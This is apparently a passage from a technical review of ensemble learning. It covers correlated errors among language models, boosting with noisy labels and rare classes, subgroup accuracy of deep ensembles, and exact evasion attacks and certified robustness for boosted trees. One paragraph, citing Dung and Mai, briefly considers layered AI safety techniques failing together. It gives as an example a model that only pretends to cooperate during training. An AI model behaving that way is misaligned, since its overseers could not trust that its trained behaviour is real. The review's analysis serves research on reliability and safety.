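*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result by Nogueira and co-authors, who found that combining models gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the models failed independently. The gain depended much more on which models they combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

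### Language models that fail together

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

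Random guessing is a weak baseline for agreement between models' errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, shared mistakes make a vote less accurate whatever their cause. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the analysis controlled for company and design. Goel and co-authors, also in 2025, used a different measure and likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This may be because the questions a strong model still gets wrong are mostly misleading ones.

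*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, comes close to measuring the difficulty function. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the answers' deviations from their mean were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But the average errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme cases were given less weight. Averaging repeated answers therefore reduces a model's random variation but not the error it shares with other models. Faulty reference answers explain little of this shared error, since removing the suspect questions changed it by only about 5%.

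Correlations between pairs can also understate the number of inputs on which every member fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts only 2.3%. The chance that two members both fail depends only on the mean and variance of θ, while the chance that all 67 fail depends on how many inputs have θ very close to 1. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be from 3% to 8%. Choosing among these models' answers cannot solve a problem that all of them get wrong.

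A vote can also be less accurate than its best member when some members have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The study attributes the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but weaker members also lower a vote's accuracy, and comparing the vote with the best model can't separate the two effects. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a weighted vote of 17 models that answer questions about images did slightly better than the best model, scoring 86.7% compared with 86.3%.

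Not every task shows this pattern. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Pali Buddhist texts and found major errors in 150 passages. In 132 of those passages, only one model's translation had a major error, and in none did all four. However, the judges only looked at translations that an earlier screening had flagged as unusual, so they may have missed errors in the other models' translations of the same passages.

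The same argument applies to layers of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The probability of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 0.1 if they always coincide. Dung and Mai also compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They judge that three techniques that train a model on feedback from humans or weaker AI systems share at least five of seven possible causes of failure, such as a model that only pretends to cooperate during training. These judgements are tentative and based on theory rather than measured failure rates.

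### Boosted members are dependent by design

Squaring θ(x) to get the chance that two members both fail on input x assumes that the members train separately. Boosted members don't, so their failures aren't independent even on a fixed input, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

On the training examples, this dependence can be very helpful. In Schapire's toy example, no two of the three base classifiers failed on the same point, so their majority vote made no mistakes. If the three classifiers had been independent, each with the same 30% error, each pair would have failed together on 9% of points, and the majority vote would have been wrong on 22%. In this example, boosting produced the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller hoped to get from different methods.

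Once an ensemble has hundreds of members, boosting cannot prevent every pair from failing on the same inputs. For any finished ensemble, boosted or not, the average chance that two members drawn by vote weight both fail on an input is E[W²], where W is the wrong share of the vote. (The draw can pick the same member twice, but this makes little difference in a large ensemble with spread-out vote weights.) This average is never less than (E W)², the value it would have if the two members failed independently. It reaches that minimum when W is the same on every input, and if that constant share is below 1/2, the vote is always right. Boosting pushes W toward a constant share below 1/2, but only on the training set.

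Making an ensemble's members differ during training does not necessarily reduce the failures they share on new inputs. Theisen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Abe and co-authors, which found that deep ensembles gain little from training methods that encourage their members to differ. An adversary may also find changes to an input that fool many members at once, even if their ordinary mistakes do not overlap.

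The difficulty function does apply to whole boosted classifiers trained on separate data, such as the three AdaBoost runs described earlier, each on a third of the training data. Splitting the data can increase errors on a rare class. Suppose, for simplicity, that a fraud detector catches account takeovers if its training data contain at least one and misses them all otherwise. As before, a training set of 10,000 payments has a 37% chance of containing none. A third of that data has a 72% chance, and the vote misses account takeovers if at least two of the three runs have none in their training data, which happens about 80% of the time.

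## Experiments with mislabelled examples, rare classes and small groups

Suppose a training set of 10,000 payments contains one account takeover, which looks much like the legitimate payments around it. The first few base classifiers will probably get it wrong, and AdaBoost will keep raising its weight until a later one gets it right. AdaBoost would do the same for a legitimate payment mislabelled as fraud. The weights depend only on whether each answer matches the label, so AdaBoost cannot distinguish a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one.

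The weights of repeatedly missed examples grow quickly. If every base classifier has a weighted error of 40%, each round multiplies the weight of a missed example by 1.5 relative to that of a correctly classified one. After 20 misses in a row, an example has about 3,300 times the weight of one that was never missed.

Mislabelled examples can also outnumber the rare ones. The fraud detector's test month had 998,400 legitimate payments and 100 takeovers. If customers dispute one in a thousand legitimate payments because they have forgotten making them, a training set from a similar month will contain about 1,000 false "fraud" labels, ten for every takeover.

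### Early experiments with added noise

In the 1990s, researchers noticed that boosting usually beat bagging but occasionally did worse than a single classifier. In *Popular Ensemble Methods*, Opitz and Maclin (1999) compared boosting and bagging on 23 datasets, with 25 base classifiers in each ensemble. With decision trees, AdaBoost had a lower test error than bagging on 16 datasets and a higher one on six. On a letter-recognition task, a single tree was wrong 14.0% of the time, bagged trees 7.0% and boosted trees 3.9%.

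Boosting was less reliable with neural networks. AdaBoost did worse than a single network on four datasets. On one of these, a heart disease dataset, AdaBoost raised the error from 18.6% to 21.1%, while bagging reduced it to 17.0%. Bagging did worse than a single network on only one dataset, by 0.2 percentage points.

To find out whether noise was responsible, Opitz and Maclin corrupted the training data of four datasets at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and trained ensembles of networks on it. As the noise increased, bagging's advantage over a single network generally grew, while AdaBoost's grew much less and sometimes shrank. But the noise affected the input features as well as the labels, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mislabelling. One of the datasets has 19 features, so 5% noise alters at least one value in about 64% of its examples.

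A second experiment used artificial data in which a straight boundary separated the two classes and 20% of the examples were mislabelled, all on one side of the boundary. The base classifiers were perceptrons, simple networks that can represent such a boundary on their own. As the ensembles grew, error sometimes rose with boosting but not with bagging. Opitz and Maclin designed this test to mislead boosting, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how often. In 2000, Thomas Dietterich compared bagging, boosting and randomised decision trees and also found AdaBoost weak on noisy data, so the problem is not confined to neural networks.

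### Long and Servedio's theorem

In 2008, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that random label noise can defeat any boosting algorithm that minimises a convex potential, which is a smooth loss that falls less and less steeply as the score moves toward the right label. AdaBoost's exponential loss and the logistic loss of LogitBoost, a variant of AdaBoost, are both convex potentials. A journal version of the proof followed in 2010.

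*The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem for any convex potential and any noise rate between 0 and 1/2. For each potential and noise rate, there is a dataset that some vote classifies perfectly. If its labels are flipped at random at that rate, minimising the potential produces a vote that is no more accurate than a coin toss on the original labels.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes the dataset behind the proof. It has four examples, all with the correct label +1, and the two base classifiers return numbers instead of labels. The table uses 0.05 for a quantity that the proof leaves open, and its last column gives the score after noise is added.

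| Example | First base classifier | Second base classifier | Score after training with 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.27 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| C (same as B) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The first base classifier is positive on all four examples, so using it alone gives no errors. To add 10% noise, we train on nine correctly labelled copies of each example and one copy with the label flipped. The vote weights that minimise the exponential loss are then about 1.27 and 2.01, and the weighted vote misclassifies B and C.

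With clean labels, increasing the first base classifier's weight would keep pushing the loss toward zero. Noise prevents this because A's score equals that weight, and the loss on A's mislabelled copy grows exponentially with A's score. At a weight of 1.27, the first base classifier adds only 0.06 to the scores of B, C and D, so the second base classifier determines whether they are classified correctly. Increasing the second classifier's weight raises D's score five times as fast as it lowers the scores of B and C, so the total loss is lowest when D is right and B and C are wrong.

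The theorem is about the worst dataset, which is different from the five targets for a finished classifier. It shows that limiting the weights is not always enough, but it doesn't imply that boosting fails on most noisy data. Before normalisation, an example with a score of −5 has a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148 under the exponential loss but less than 1 under the logistic loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes LogitBoost as reputedly less sensitive to noise than AdaBoost, but still vulnerable when many labels are wrong.

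### Is the loss to blame?

Many later papers cite the theorem as proof that convex losses are unsuited to noisy data. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had called it unclear whether the loss, the algorithm or a combination of the two was responsible for the early results. Mansour and colleagues argue that the class of models is the problem on this dataset.

With 10% noise, each of the four examples has a 90% chance of carrying the label +1. For any one example taken alone, the expected exponential loss is lowest at a score of ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, which gives the right label. But a weighted vote of these two base classifiers has only two weights to adjust, and no choice of weights gives all four examples that score, although a decision tree with a single leaf could.

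Mansour and colleagues also present ModaBoost, a boosting algorithm that follows the same general recipe as the algorithms in the theorem but can build several kinds of model. On this dataset, it fails if it builds a weighted vote of the two base classifiers, but learns the best possible prediction at any noise level below one half if it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. A convex loss is therefore not enough to cause the failure. They do not attribute the failure to the model class alone either, since it needs a particular combination of loss, algorithm and model.

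This reply is also limited, because it assumes that the training data cover every possible input and so leaves out how well the classifier does on new ones. Each mislabelled copy in the dataset also comes with nine correct copies of the same input, which outvote it within a leaf. Most payments in a bank's records, however, occur only once. A tree flexible enough to separate them all can give a mislabelled payment its own leaf, where there are no correct copies to outvote it.

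### Giving up on difficult examples

Yoav Freund's BrownBoost (2001) uses a non-convex loss so that it can abandon examples that stay wrong. It runs for a fixed amount of "time", c, and each base classifier uses up some of it. If s is the time left and r is an example's running score in favour of its label, the example's weight is

exp(−(r + s)²/c)

The weight is highest at r = −s and falls as r moves away from −s in either direction. The user sets c by choosing how much training error to accept, and 10% corresponds to c ≈ 1.35. When s has fallen to 0.2, an example with r = −0.2 has a weight of 1, one with r = −2 has 0.09, and one with r = −3 has 0.003. AdaBoost would give the example with r = −3 the largest weight of the three.

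The experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* support Freund's claim that a non-convex loss protects against random label noise. An earlier comparison by Ross McDonald, David Hand and Idris Eckley (2003) gave less clear support. On real datasets with artificial label noise, BrownBoost had a lower test error than AdaBoost, but LogitBoost, which has a convex loss, did as well as BrownBoost.

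BrownBoost relies on the assumption that the examples it repeatedly misclassifies are mostly mislabelled. But it also repeatedly misclassifies takeovers that look like ordinary payments. If the bank accepts a training error of even 0.1%, BrownBoost can misclassify every takeover and still meet that target, since takeovers make up only 0.01% of payments. Protecting against mislabelling can therefore increase errors on rare classes. To avoid this, the bank needs some information besides how hard each payment is to classify. For example, investigators could recheck the labels of the payments with the largest weights.

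### Weighting a rare class

When the rare class has a name, the user can give its examples more weight from the start. Suppose each fraud starts with k times the weight of a legitimate payment, and p is the probability that a payment with certain features is fraudulent. The score that minimises AdaBoost's exponential loss for such payments is

½ ln(kp/(1 − p)) = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) + ½ ln k

Class weights therefore add the same constant, ½ ln k, to every score. Keeping equal weights and lowering the decision threshold by that constant would give the same classifier. If a missed fraud costs 400 times as much as a false alarm, the constant is 3.0, and the classifier flags any payment with a fraud probability above about 0.25%.

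In practice the two methods can differ, because the starting weights also affect which base classifiers the booster picks, and a limited set of base classifiers may not reach the ideal score. Some boosting variants change the class balance in every round. SMOTEBoost adds artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, and RUSBoost discards examples of the common class at random.

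AdaBoost's own reweighting increases the weight of misclassified examples whatever their class, and Gupta and colleagues found that it can increase the error on the worst class. Class weights instead increase the weight of every example labelled as a chosen class, which also magnifies the effect of labelling errors in that class. In the example with ten false "fraud" labels for every takeover, multiplying the weight of all "fraud" examples leaves that ratio unchanged.

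### Boosted trees and small groups in tables

A group such as older women usually contains examples of both labels, so class weights do not target it. Boosted trees do nothing special to protect such groups, but they did well in a large comparison. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained more than 340,000 configurations of 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, for tasks such as predicting income, diabetes or credit risk. They divided each dataset into four groups using two yes/no attributes, usually race and sex.

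Gardner and colleagues compared tree ensembles (random forests and three versions of gradient boosting) with other methods, including neural networks trained with Group DRO or to minimise tail loss, and fairness methods applied to gradient-boosted trees. When they picked the configuration of each model with the highest average accuracy, none of the other methods did significantly better than the tree ensembles on the worst group in any table. XGBoost had significantly higher average and worst-group accuracy than the DRO networks on three of the four largest tables. With other configurations, other methods had the highest worst-group accuracy on two tables, but the differences were not statistically significant.

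The choice of configuration mattered more for the networks than for XGBoost. When Gardner and colleagues chose models by tail loss instead of accuracy, XGBoost's worst-group accuracy stayed near its best level, but some of the robust networks lost a significant amount. Trees also ran much faster. On the largest table, 12,000 XGBoost runs took one day on a single processor, or about seven seconds each. One kind of robust network took 58 days of GPU time for 3,250 runs, or about 26 minutes each.

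These results don't show that boosting is what helps small groups. The random forests did well without boosting, and the study included no single trees, so it can't separate the effect of trees from the effect of combining them. The robust losses were also tested only on neural networks, because they need a model that changes smoothly with its parameters. Gardner and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that tree ensembles predict well on tabular data. In their data, the median correlation between average and worst-group accuracy was 0.87. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) likewise traces an ensemble's fairness to its base classifiers, and finds that the settings of each ensemble method can make the ensemble fairer or less fair.

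If high average accuracy explains good worst-group performance, the newer foundation models for tables, which now outperform boosted trees on broad benchmarks, may also do better on the worst group. The 2022 comparison predates these models. Its groups, defined by race and sex, are also far larger than the rare cases in the fraud example, so a correlation found among them is weak evidence about a group that makes up 0.01% of the data.

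### Do deep ensembles help the worst-off group?

Two studies of deep ensembles reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) combined 20 networks with the same design and training data. They tracked the ten image classes that a single network classified most accurately and the ten it classified least accurately. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one network and of the ensemble. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet and VGG are network designs.

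| Dataset and network | All classes | Best ten | Worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 73.6 → 78.2 | 92.0 → 94.2 | 49.7 → 59.1 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 71.2 → 77.0 | 91.5 → 92.9 | 44.4 → 57.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet50 | 55.0 → 60.4 | 86.2 → 87.4 | 22.0 → 28.1 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 60.4 → 67.0 | 89.2 → 90.3 | 26.2 → 38.7 |

In all four rows, the worst classes gained more percentage points than the best ones. The average levelled off after four or five networks, but the worst ten classes were still improving at 20. The relative gain in the worst classes was also larger on artificially corrupted images. It was about 40% for the most severe corruption and 20% for the mildest.

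The size of the advantage depends on the measure. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the ensemble removed 19% of the errors in the worst ten classes but 27% in the best ten. Choosing the worst classes by one network's results probably also exaggerates the ensemble's gain on them, because some of that network's errors were due to chance and a second network trained in the same way would probably have done a little better there too.

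Another experiment avoids this problem because it fixes the group in advance. The task was again to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men make up about 0.9% of the images. Compared with a single network, an ensemble of 20 raised average accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0% and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%, but it still misclassified 78% of them. With two labels, a majority vote can at most double its members' average accuracy, so voting alone can't explain a gain of this size. Either the single network was less accurate on blond men than the average member, or averaging probabilities helped, because it lets a few confident networks outweigh many less confident ones.

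In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles can widen the gap between groups. They trained 1,000 networks and tested ensembles of ten on 15 combinations of task and group, using two datasets of face images and one of chest X-rays. One of their measures is the gap between groups in true positive rate, which is the share of a group's members with the positive label whom the classifier identifies correctly. Three of the results for faces follow, each comparing an average single network with the ensemble.

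| Task and dataset | Groups compared | Accuracy (%) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, FairFace | men and women | 79.4 → 81.6 | 15.3 → 17.1 |
| Age, UTKFace | men and women | 78.2 → 79.6 | 24.0 → 25.5 |
| Gender, FairFace | under 40, and 40 or over | 89.9 → 91.3 | 11.4 → 10.7 |

The largest changes in the gaps were increases, but some gaps shrank, as in the last row, and others hardly changed. In the first row, the ensemble identified a larger share of the men with the positive label and about the same share of the women with that label. On the chest X-rays, the gap between younger and older patients rose from 17.4 to 18.2 points.

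### A smaller error and a smaller gap

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Schweighofer and colleagues also report that accuracy rose for both groups in all 15 of their comparisons, including those where a gap widened. For example, if one group's error falls from 20% to 15% and the other's from 30% to 27%, predictions become more accurate for both groups, but the gap grows from 10 to 12 percentage points.

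Whether a group's error or the gap between groups matters more depends on the use. A patient mainly needs a correct diagnosis, so a lower error for the patient's group is an improvement even if another group's error fell more. When people compete for a limited number of loans or jobs, the gap itself can matter. The gap can also shrink because the better-served group gets worse results, without the error falling for any group.

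The worst-group error therefore fell in these accuracy comparisons. This supports using deep ensembles over single networks for the groups studied, but it doesn't guarantee a low error for any of them, as the results for blond men show.

### Disagreement on the small group

Combining networks can help on a group only if their predictions for that group differ. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, Ko and colleagues found that two networks gave different answers on 39.9% of images from the worst ten classes, but on only 7.8% of images from the best ten. Some networks were therefore right on many of the images with high values of the difficulty function. The order of the training examples caused most of the differences between training runs, and the random initial weights caused fairly little.

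Schweighofer and colleagues measured disagreement between ensemble members as the logarithm of the average probability they gave the right label, minus the average of the logarithms of their individual probabilities. If two members give the right label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the measure is 0.51, but if both give 0.5, it is zero, although the average probability is the same. Groups differed clearly on this measure where the gap between them changed noticeably, and were nearly equal where the gap stayed the same.

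They then created such a difference on purpose. Networks had to distinguish T-shirts from shirts in pairs of pictures. In one group, each pair was the same picture repeated, and in the other it was two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The networks had more ways to reach an answer for the second group, and their predictions varied more there. The ensemble raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, almost entirely by improving results for the second group, and the gap in true positive rates between the groups grew from 8.0 to 13.3 percentage points.

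A further test mixed random noise with a real picture to make the second picture. As the real picture's share rose from 0% to 20%, 40% and 100%, the ensemble's effect on the gap grew from roughly zero to 1.4, 3.7 and 5.5 points. This supports disagreement as the cause, though not conclusively, because a clearer second picture also adds useful information.

Deep ensembles therefore tend to narrow the gap between groups when their networks disagree more on the worse-off group, as in the image classes that Ko and colleagues studied. They tend to widen it when the networks disagree more on the better-off group. A developer can measure this before deployment, but only with enough labelled examples from each group.

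### Group labels and decision thresholds

Changing the decision threshold can reduce a gap between groups without retraining. Schweighofer and colleagues used a method by Moritz Hardt and co-authors that sets a separate threshold for each group on validation data. The method suited the ensembles because their average probabilities matched the true frequencies better than those of single networks. A single network's accuracy was similar at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, whereas an ensemble had a clear best threshold for each group.

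In gender recognition on FairFace, using separate thresholds for the two age groups cut the ensemble's gap in true positive rates from 10.7 to 5.4 points and left accuracy at 91.3%. Schweighofer and colleagues also tried two ways of giving the ensemble's networks different weights, but neither did significantly better than equal weights.

Thresholds set on one dataset may not suit another. Schweighofer and colleagues used FairFace to set thresholds for the same task on UTKFace, where the rates at which the two groups received the positive label initially differed by 18.1 points. The thresholds were meant to reduce this difference to 5 points but reduced it to only 11.7.

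Separate thresholds also require the group label at prediction time. Group DRO and class weights need labels only during training, and an ordinary deep ensemble needs them only to check its results. A bank may know a customer's age when a payment arrives, but it can't set a separate threshold for account takeovers because it doesn't yet know which payments are takeovers. It can only lower the threshold for all payments that might be takeovers and accept more false alarms among the legitimate ones.

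## Exact attacks on boosted trees and proofs of their robustness

The experiments on rare classes and small groups measured errors on inputs that nobody had altered to fool the classifier. A thief who can adjust a payment will look for a change that flips the classifier's answer. This is called evasion. For boosted trees, a computer can often find the smallest such change exactly, or prove that no change within the perturbation radius r will flip the answer.

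This change can be small even when the vote is unanimous, as with the 100 stumps that split on the amount. It can also be small when the stumps use different features. Suppose three stumps each split a different feature at 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an input has the value 0.52 in all three. Every stump votes for the right label, so the voting margin is 1. Lowering each feature by 0.03 brings all three values to 0.49 and reverses every vote.

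Reversing two votes is enough to change the majority, and reversing each one takes a change of just over 0.02. The distance to the boundary depends on the norm we use to measure the size of a change.

| Norm | What it measures | Distance to the boundary here |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.04 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.028 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one feature | 0.02 |

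Most work on trees uses L∞, which lets the adversary change every feature by up to r at the same time.

### Why evasion is NP-complete

A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so there are finitely many cases to check. But 20 features with ten thresholds each already give 11²⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proves that finding an evading input is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true/false values for a set of variables satisfies every clause on a list. Each clause has a form like "A or not B or C".

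The proof turns any such puzzle into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true". Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables. The leaf for the one combination of values that makes the clause false (here A false, B true and C false) has the value −m, where m is the number of clauses. All other leaves have the value 1.

With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13. If any clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore means solving the puzzle.

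Even with no limit on distance, deciding whether any input makes the ensemble give the other answer is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, however, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles trained on real data may be easier to evade.

### Evasion as a mixed-integer program

The problem of finding the smallest change to an input that evades the classifier can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can solve these programs, but they can take very long.

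Their toy example is a single tree. It first tests whether feature 0 is below 2. If so, it tests whether feature 0 is below 1 and outputs −2 if it is and 1 if not. Otherwise, it tests whether feature 1 is below 1 and outputs −1 if it is and 2 if not. The input (0, 3) scores −2, and the adversary wants a score of at least zero. The program has four parts.

1. Each question gets a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Here p₀ stands for "feature 0 is below 2", p₁ for "feature 0 is below 1" and p₂ for "feature 1 is below 1". The constraint p₁ ≤ p₀ rules out a number that is below 1 but not below 2.
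2. Each leaf gets a variable, from l₁ to l₄. These sum to 1, and further constraints such as l₁ + l₂ = p₀ force the input into the leaf that matches the answers.
3. The new score must have the other sign, so −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.
4. The solver minimises the distance from the original input. For L0, this is 1 − p₁ + p₂, because feature 0 has to change if p₁ is 0, and feature 1 has to change if p₂ is 1.

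The best solution raises feature 0 from 0 to 1, which leads to the leaf with value 1. For L1 and L2, only the weights in the last part differ, since the smallest change that alters the result of a test always moves a feature just past a threshold. For L∞, the solver minimises an extra variable, which added constraints keep at least as large as the change to each feature. In an ensemble, the third part adds up the values of the active leaves of all the trees. Trees that test the same condition share a variable, so the solver cannot treat the condition as true in one tree and false in another.

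### Handwritten twos and sixes

Kantchelian and colleagues used this method to compare seven models that distinguish a handwritten 2 from a 6. Each input image had 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25%, a random forest 0.20%, a neural network 0.25%, and two linear classifiers 1.5% each. The researchers then took 100 images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each that would cause an error.

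The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four norms. The linear classifiers made about six times as many mistakes on unaltered inputs, but fooling them took larger changes. Since the random forest did as badly as the boosted trees, boosting alone can't explain the weakness.

The comparison with the neural network is less certain. The solver found the smallest change that evades the trees and the linear classifiers, but for the neural network and a support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues had to use a heuristic search, which can miss smaller changes. Those two models may therefore be easier to evade than they appeared.

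They also tried to make boosted trees harder to evade, with a method called adversarial boosting. In every round, a fast search alters up to 28 pixels of each training image to lower the current ensemble's score for the correct label as much as it can. The next tree trains on both the original and the altered images, with their correct labels. Unlike ordinary boosting, which puts more weight on hard examples already in the data, this method creates new ones.

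After 1,000 rounds and 11 million altered images, the new ensemble had deeper trees and a slightly lower test error of 0.20%. It was the hardest of all the models to evade under L0, the norm used in training, but was easier to evade than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

The losses are better established than the gain. The solver had not finished on the new ensemble after a day, so the figures come from the best change it had found within an hour. The smallest change that works may be smaller, which would reduce the gain under L0 and increase the losses under the other norms.

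### Exact proofs for stumps

Stumps with the L∞ norm are an exception to the hardness result. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use the fact that each stump depends on only one feature. Under L∞, changing one feature doesn't limit how much another can change, so the adversary can find the best attack by optimizing each feature separately.

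Suppose the correct label is +1, r is 0.05, and a feature has the value 0.52. One stump adds 0.6 to the score if the feature is at least 0.50 and subtracts 0.6 otherwise. A second stump adds 0.4 if the feature is below 0.55 and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. The adversary can move the feature anywhere from 0.47 to 0.57, and the two thresholds divide that range into three parts.

| Value of the feature | First stump | Second stump | Total |
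|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 to just below 0.50 | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.50 to just below 0.55 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.55 to 0.57 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The worst total for this feature is −0.2. If the worst totals for all the other features add up to 0.5, the lowest score the adversary can reach is 0.3. Because this score is positive, no change within r can cause an error.

The computation sorts the thresholds and keeps a running total, which takes O(T log T) time for T stumps. Repeating it for every test input gives the exact robust error on the test set.

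### A tree-by-tree bound

A deeper tree can split on several features, so the worst change to one feature can depend on the changes to others. Andriushchenko and Hein instead find the lowest value that each tree can return within the radius, and add these values. The real score can't be lower than this sum, so a positive sum proves that the input is safe. If the sum is negative or zero, the input may still be safe, because the worst changes for different trees may be incompatible.

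For the two stumps above, this bound is −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0, because it allows the feature to be both below 0.50 and at least 0.55. With 0.5 from the other features, the sum is −0.5, so the proof fails even though the input is safe. The method therefore gives an upper limit on robust error, called a certified bound, and the evading inputs that an attack finds give a lower limit.

The bound is also fast enough to compute during training. Andriushchenko and Hein keep AdaBoost's exponential loss but replace the score with its lower bound, so a correctly classified example also gains weight if an adversary can easily change its classification. Each new tree is built to reduce this loss, assuming the adversary will also move features across the new tree's thresholds.

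With n training examples, each step takes time proportional to n², compared with n log n for XGBoost.

### Lower robust error and its price

The table compares ordinary boosted trees with trees trained this way. All figures are percentages of the test set, and the mixed-integer program gave the exact robust errors.

| Dataset | Radius (L∞) | Ordinary trees: test error / robust error | Robust trees: test error / robust error |
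|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| cod-rna (RNA sequences) | 0.025 | 3.4 / 37.6 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| Road signs (100 limit or roadworks) | 0.031 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 2.6 / 4.7 |

The improvement on the digits comes from where the thresholds lie. More than 80% of the pixels in this collection are fully black or fully white, with a value of 0 or 1. Ordinary training put many thresholds very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change in brightness crosses them. Robust training put nearly all of them between 0.3 and 0.7, so a pixel at 0 or 1 must change by at least 0.3 to cross one of those.

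The certified bound was also close to the exact robust error for the robust trees, at 4.1% compared with 3.8% on the digits. For the ordinary trees, the bound was 100% and the exact error was 89.6%.

Lower robust error usually came with higher test error. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often an adversary attacks. Suppose an adversary attacks a random share q of the inputs and always finds a change that causes an error if one exists. The overall error is then (1 − q) times the test error plus q times the robust error. On the digits, the robust trees have a lower overall error once q exceeds about 0.3%. The threshold is about 18% on cod-rna and about 57% on the road signs.

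The breast-cancer figures are based on few cases. They are consistent with a test set of 137 examples, in which 0.7% would be one mistake and 6.6% would be nine.

Trees also did better than stumps. Although the exact method is available for stumps, robust stumps had a test error of 3.0% and a robust error of 9.1% on the digits. Andriushchenko and Hein also trained trees on altered examples from a random search, much as in adversarial boosting. Those trees had a robust error of 15.1% on the digits, probably because the search often missed the worst change. On the full set of ten digits, their robust trees had a certified bound of 12.5% at radius 0.3, compared with 8.1% for the best certified neural network in their comparison.

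### Ensembles that are easier to verify

Some programs that prove such bounds, called verifiers, are more precise than the tree-by-tree bound and faster than the mixed-integer program. Hongge Chen and co-authors described one in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019). *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) explains their idea as a search in a graph whose nodes are the trees' leaves, grouped by tree. A line connects two leaves from different trees if some input reaches both. A set of leaves, one from each tree and all connected to each other, is then a combination that the ensemble can produce.

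Searching all the trees together is exact but slow. Solving small groups of trees exactly and adding up the results gives a bound between the exact answer and the bound from treating each tree separately. In the earlier example, grouping the two stumps would give the correct total of −0.2 instead of −1.0.

Another approach is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) requires that thresholds on the same feature in different trees lie more than 2r apart. A change of at most r can then cross thresholds in only one tree per feature, so the worst changes for different trees never conflict. Under L∞, adding up each tree's worst case therefore gives the exact worst case for the ensemble, and verification takes polynomial time.

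This "large-spread" condition limits the trees considerably when r is large. If features run from 0 to 1 and r is 0.3, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees can use any one feature. If r is 0.05, up to ten trees can use it. Calzavara and colleagues still judge their ensembles accurate enough for practical use. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), where ordinary ensembles were pruned until they met the condition, also reports only a limited loss of predictive power.

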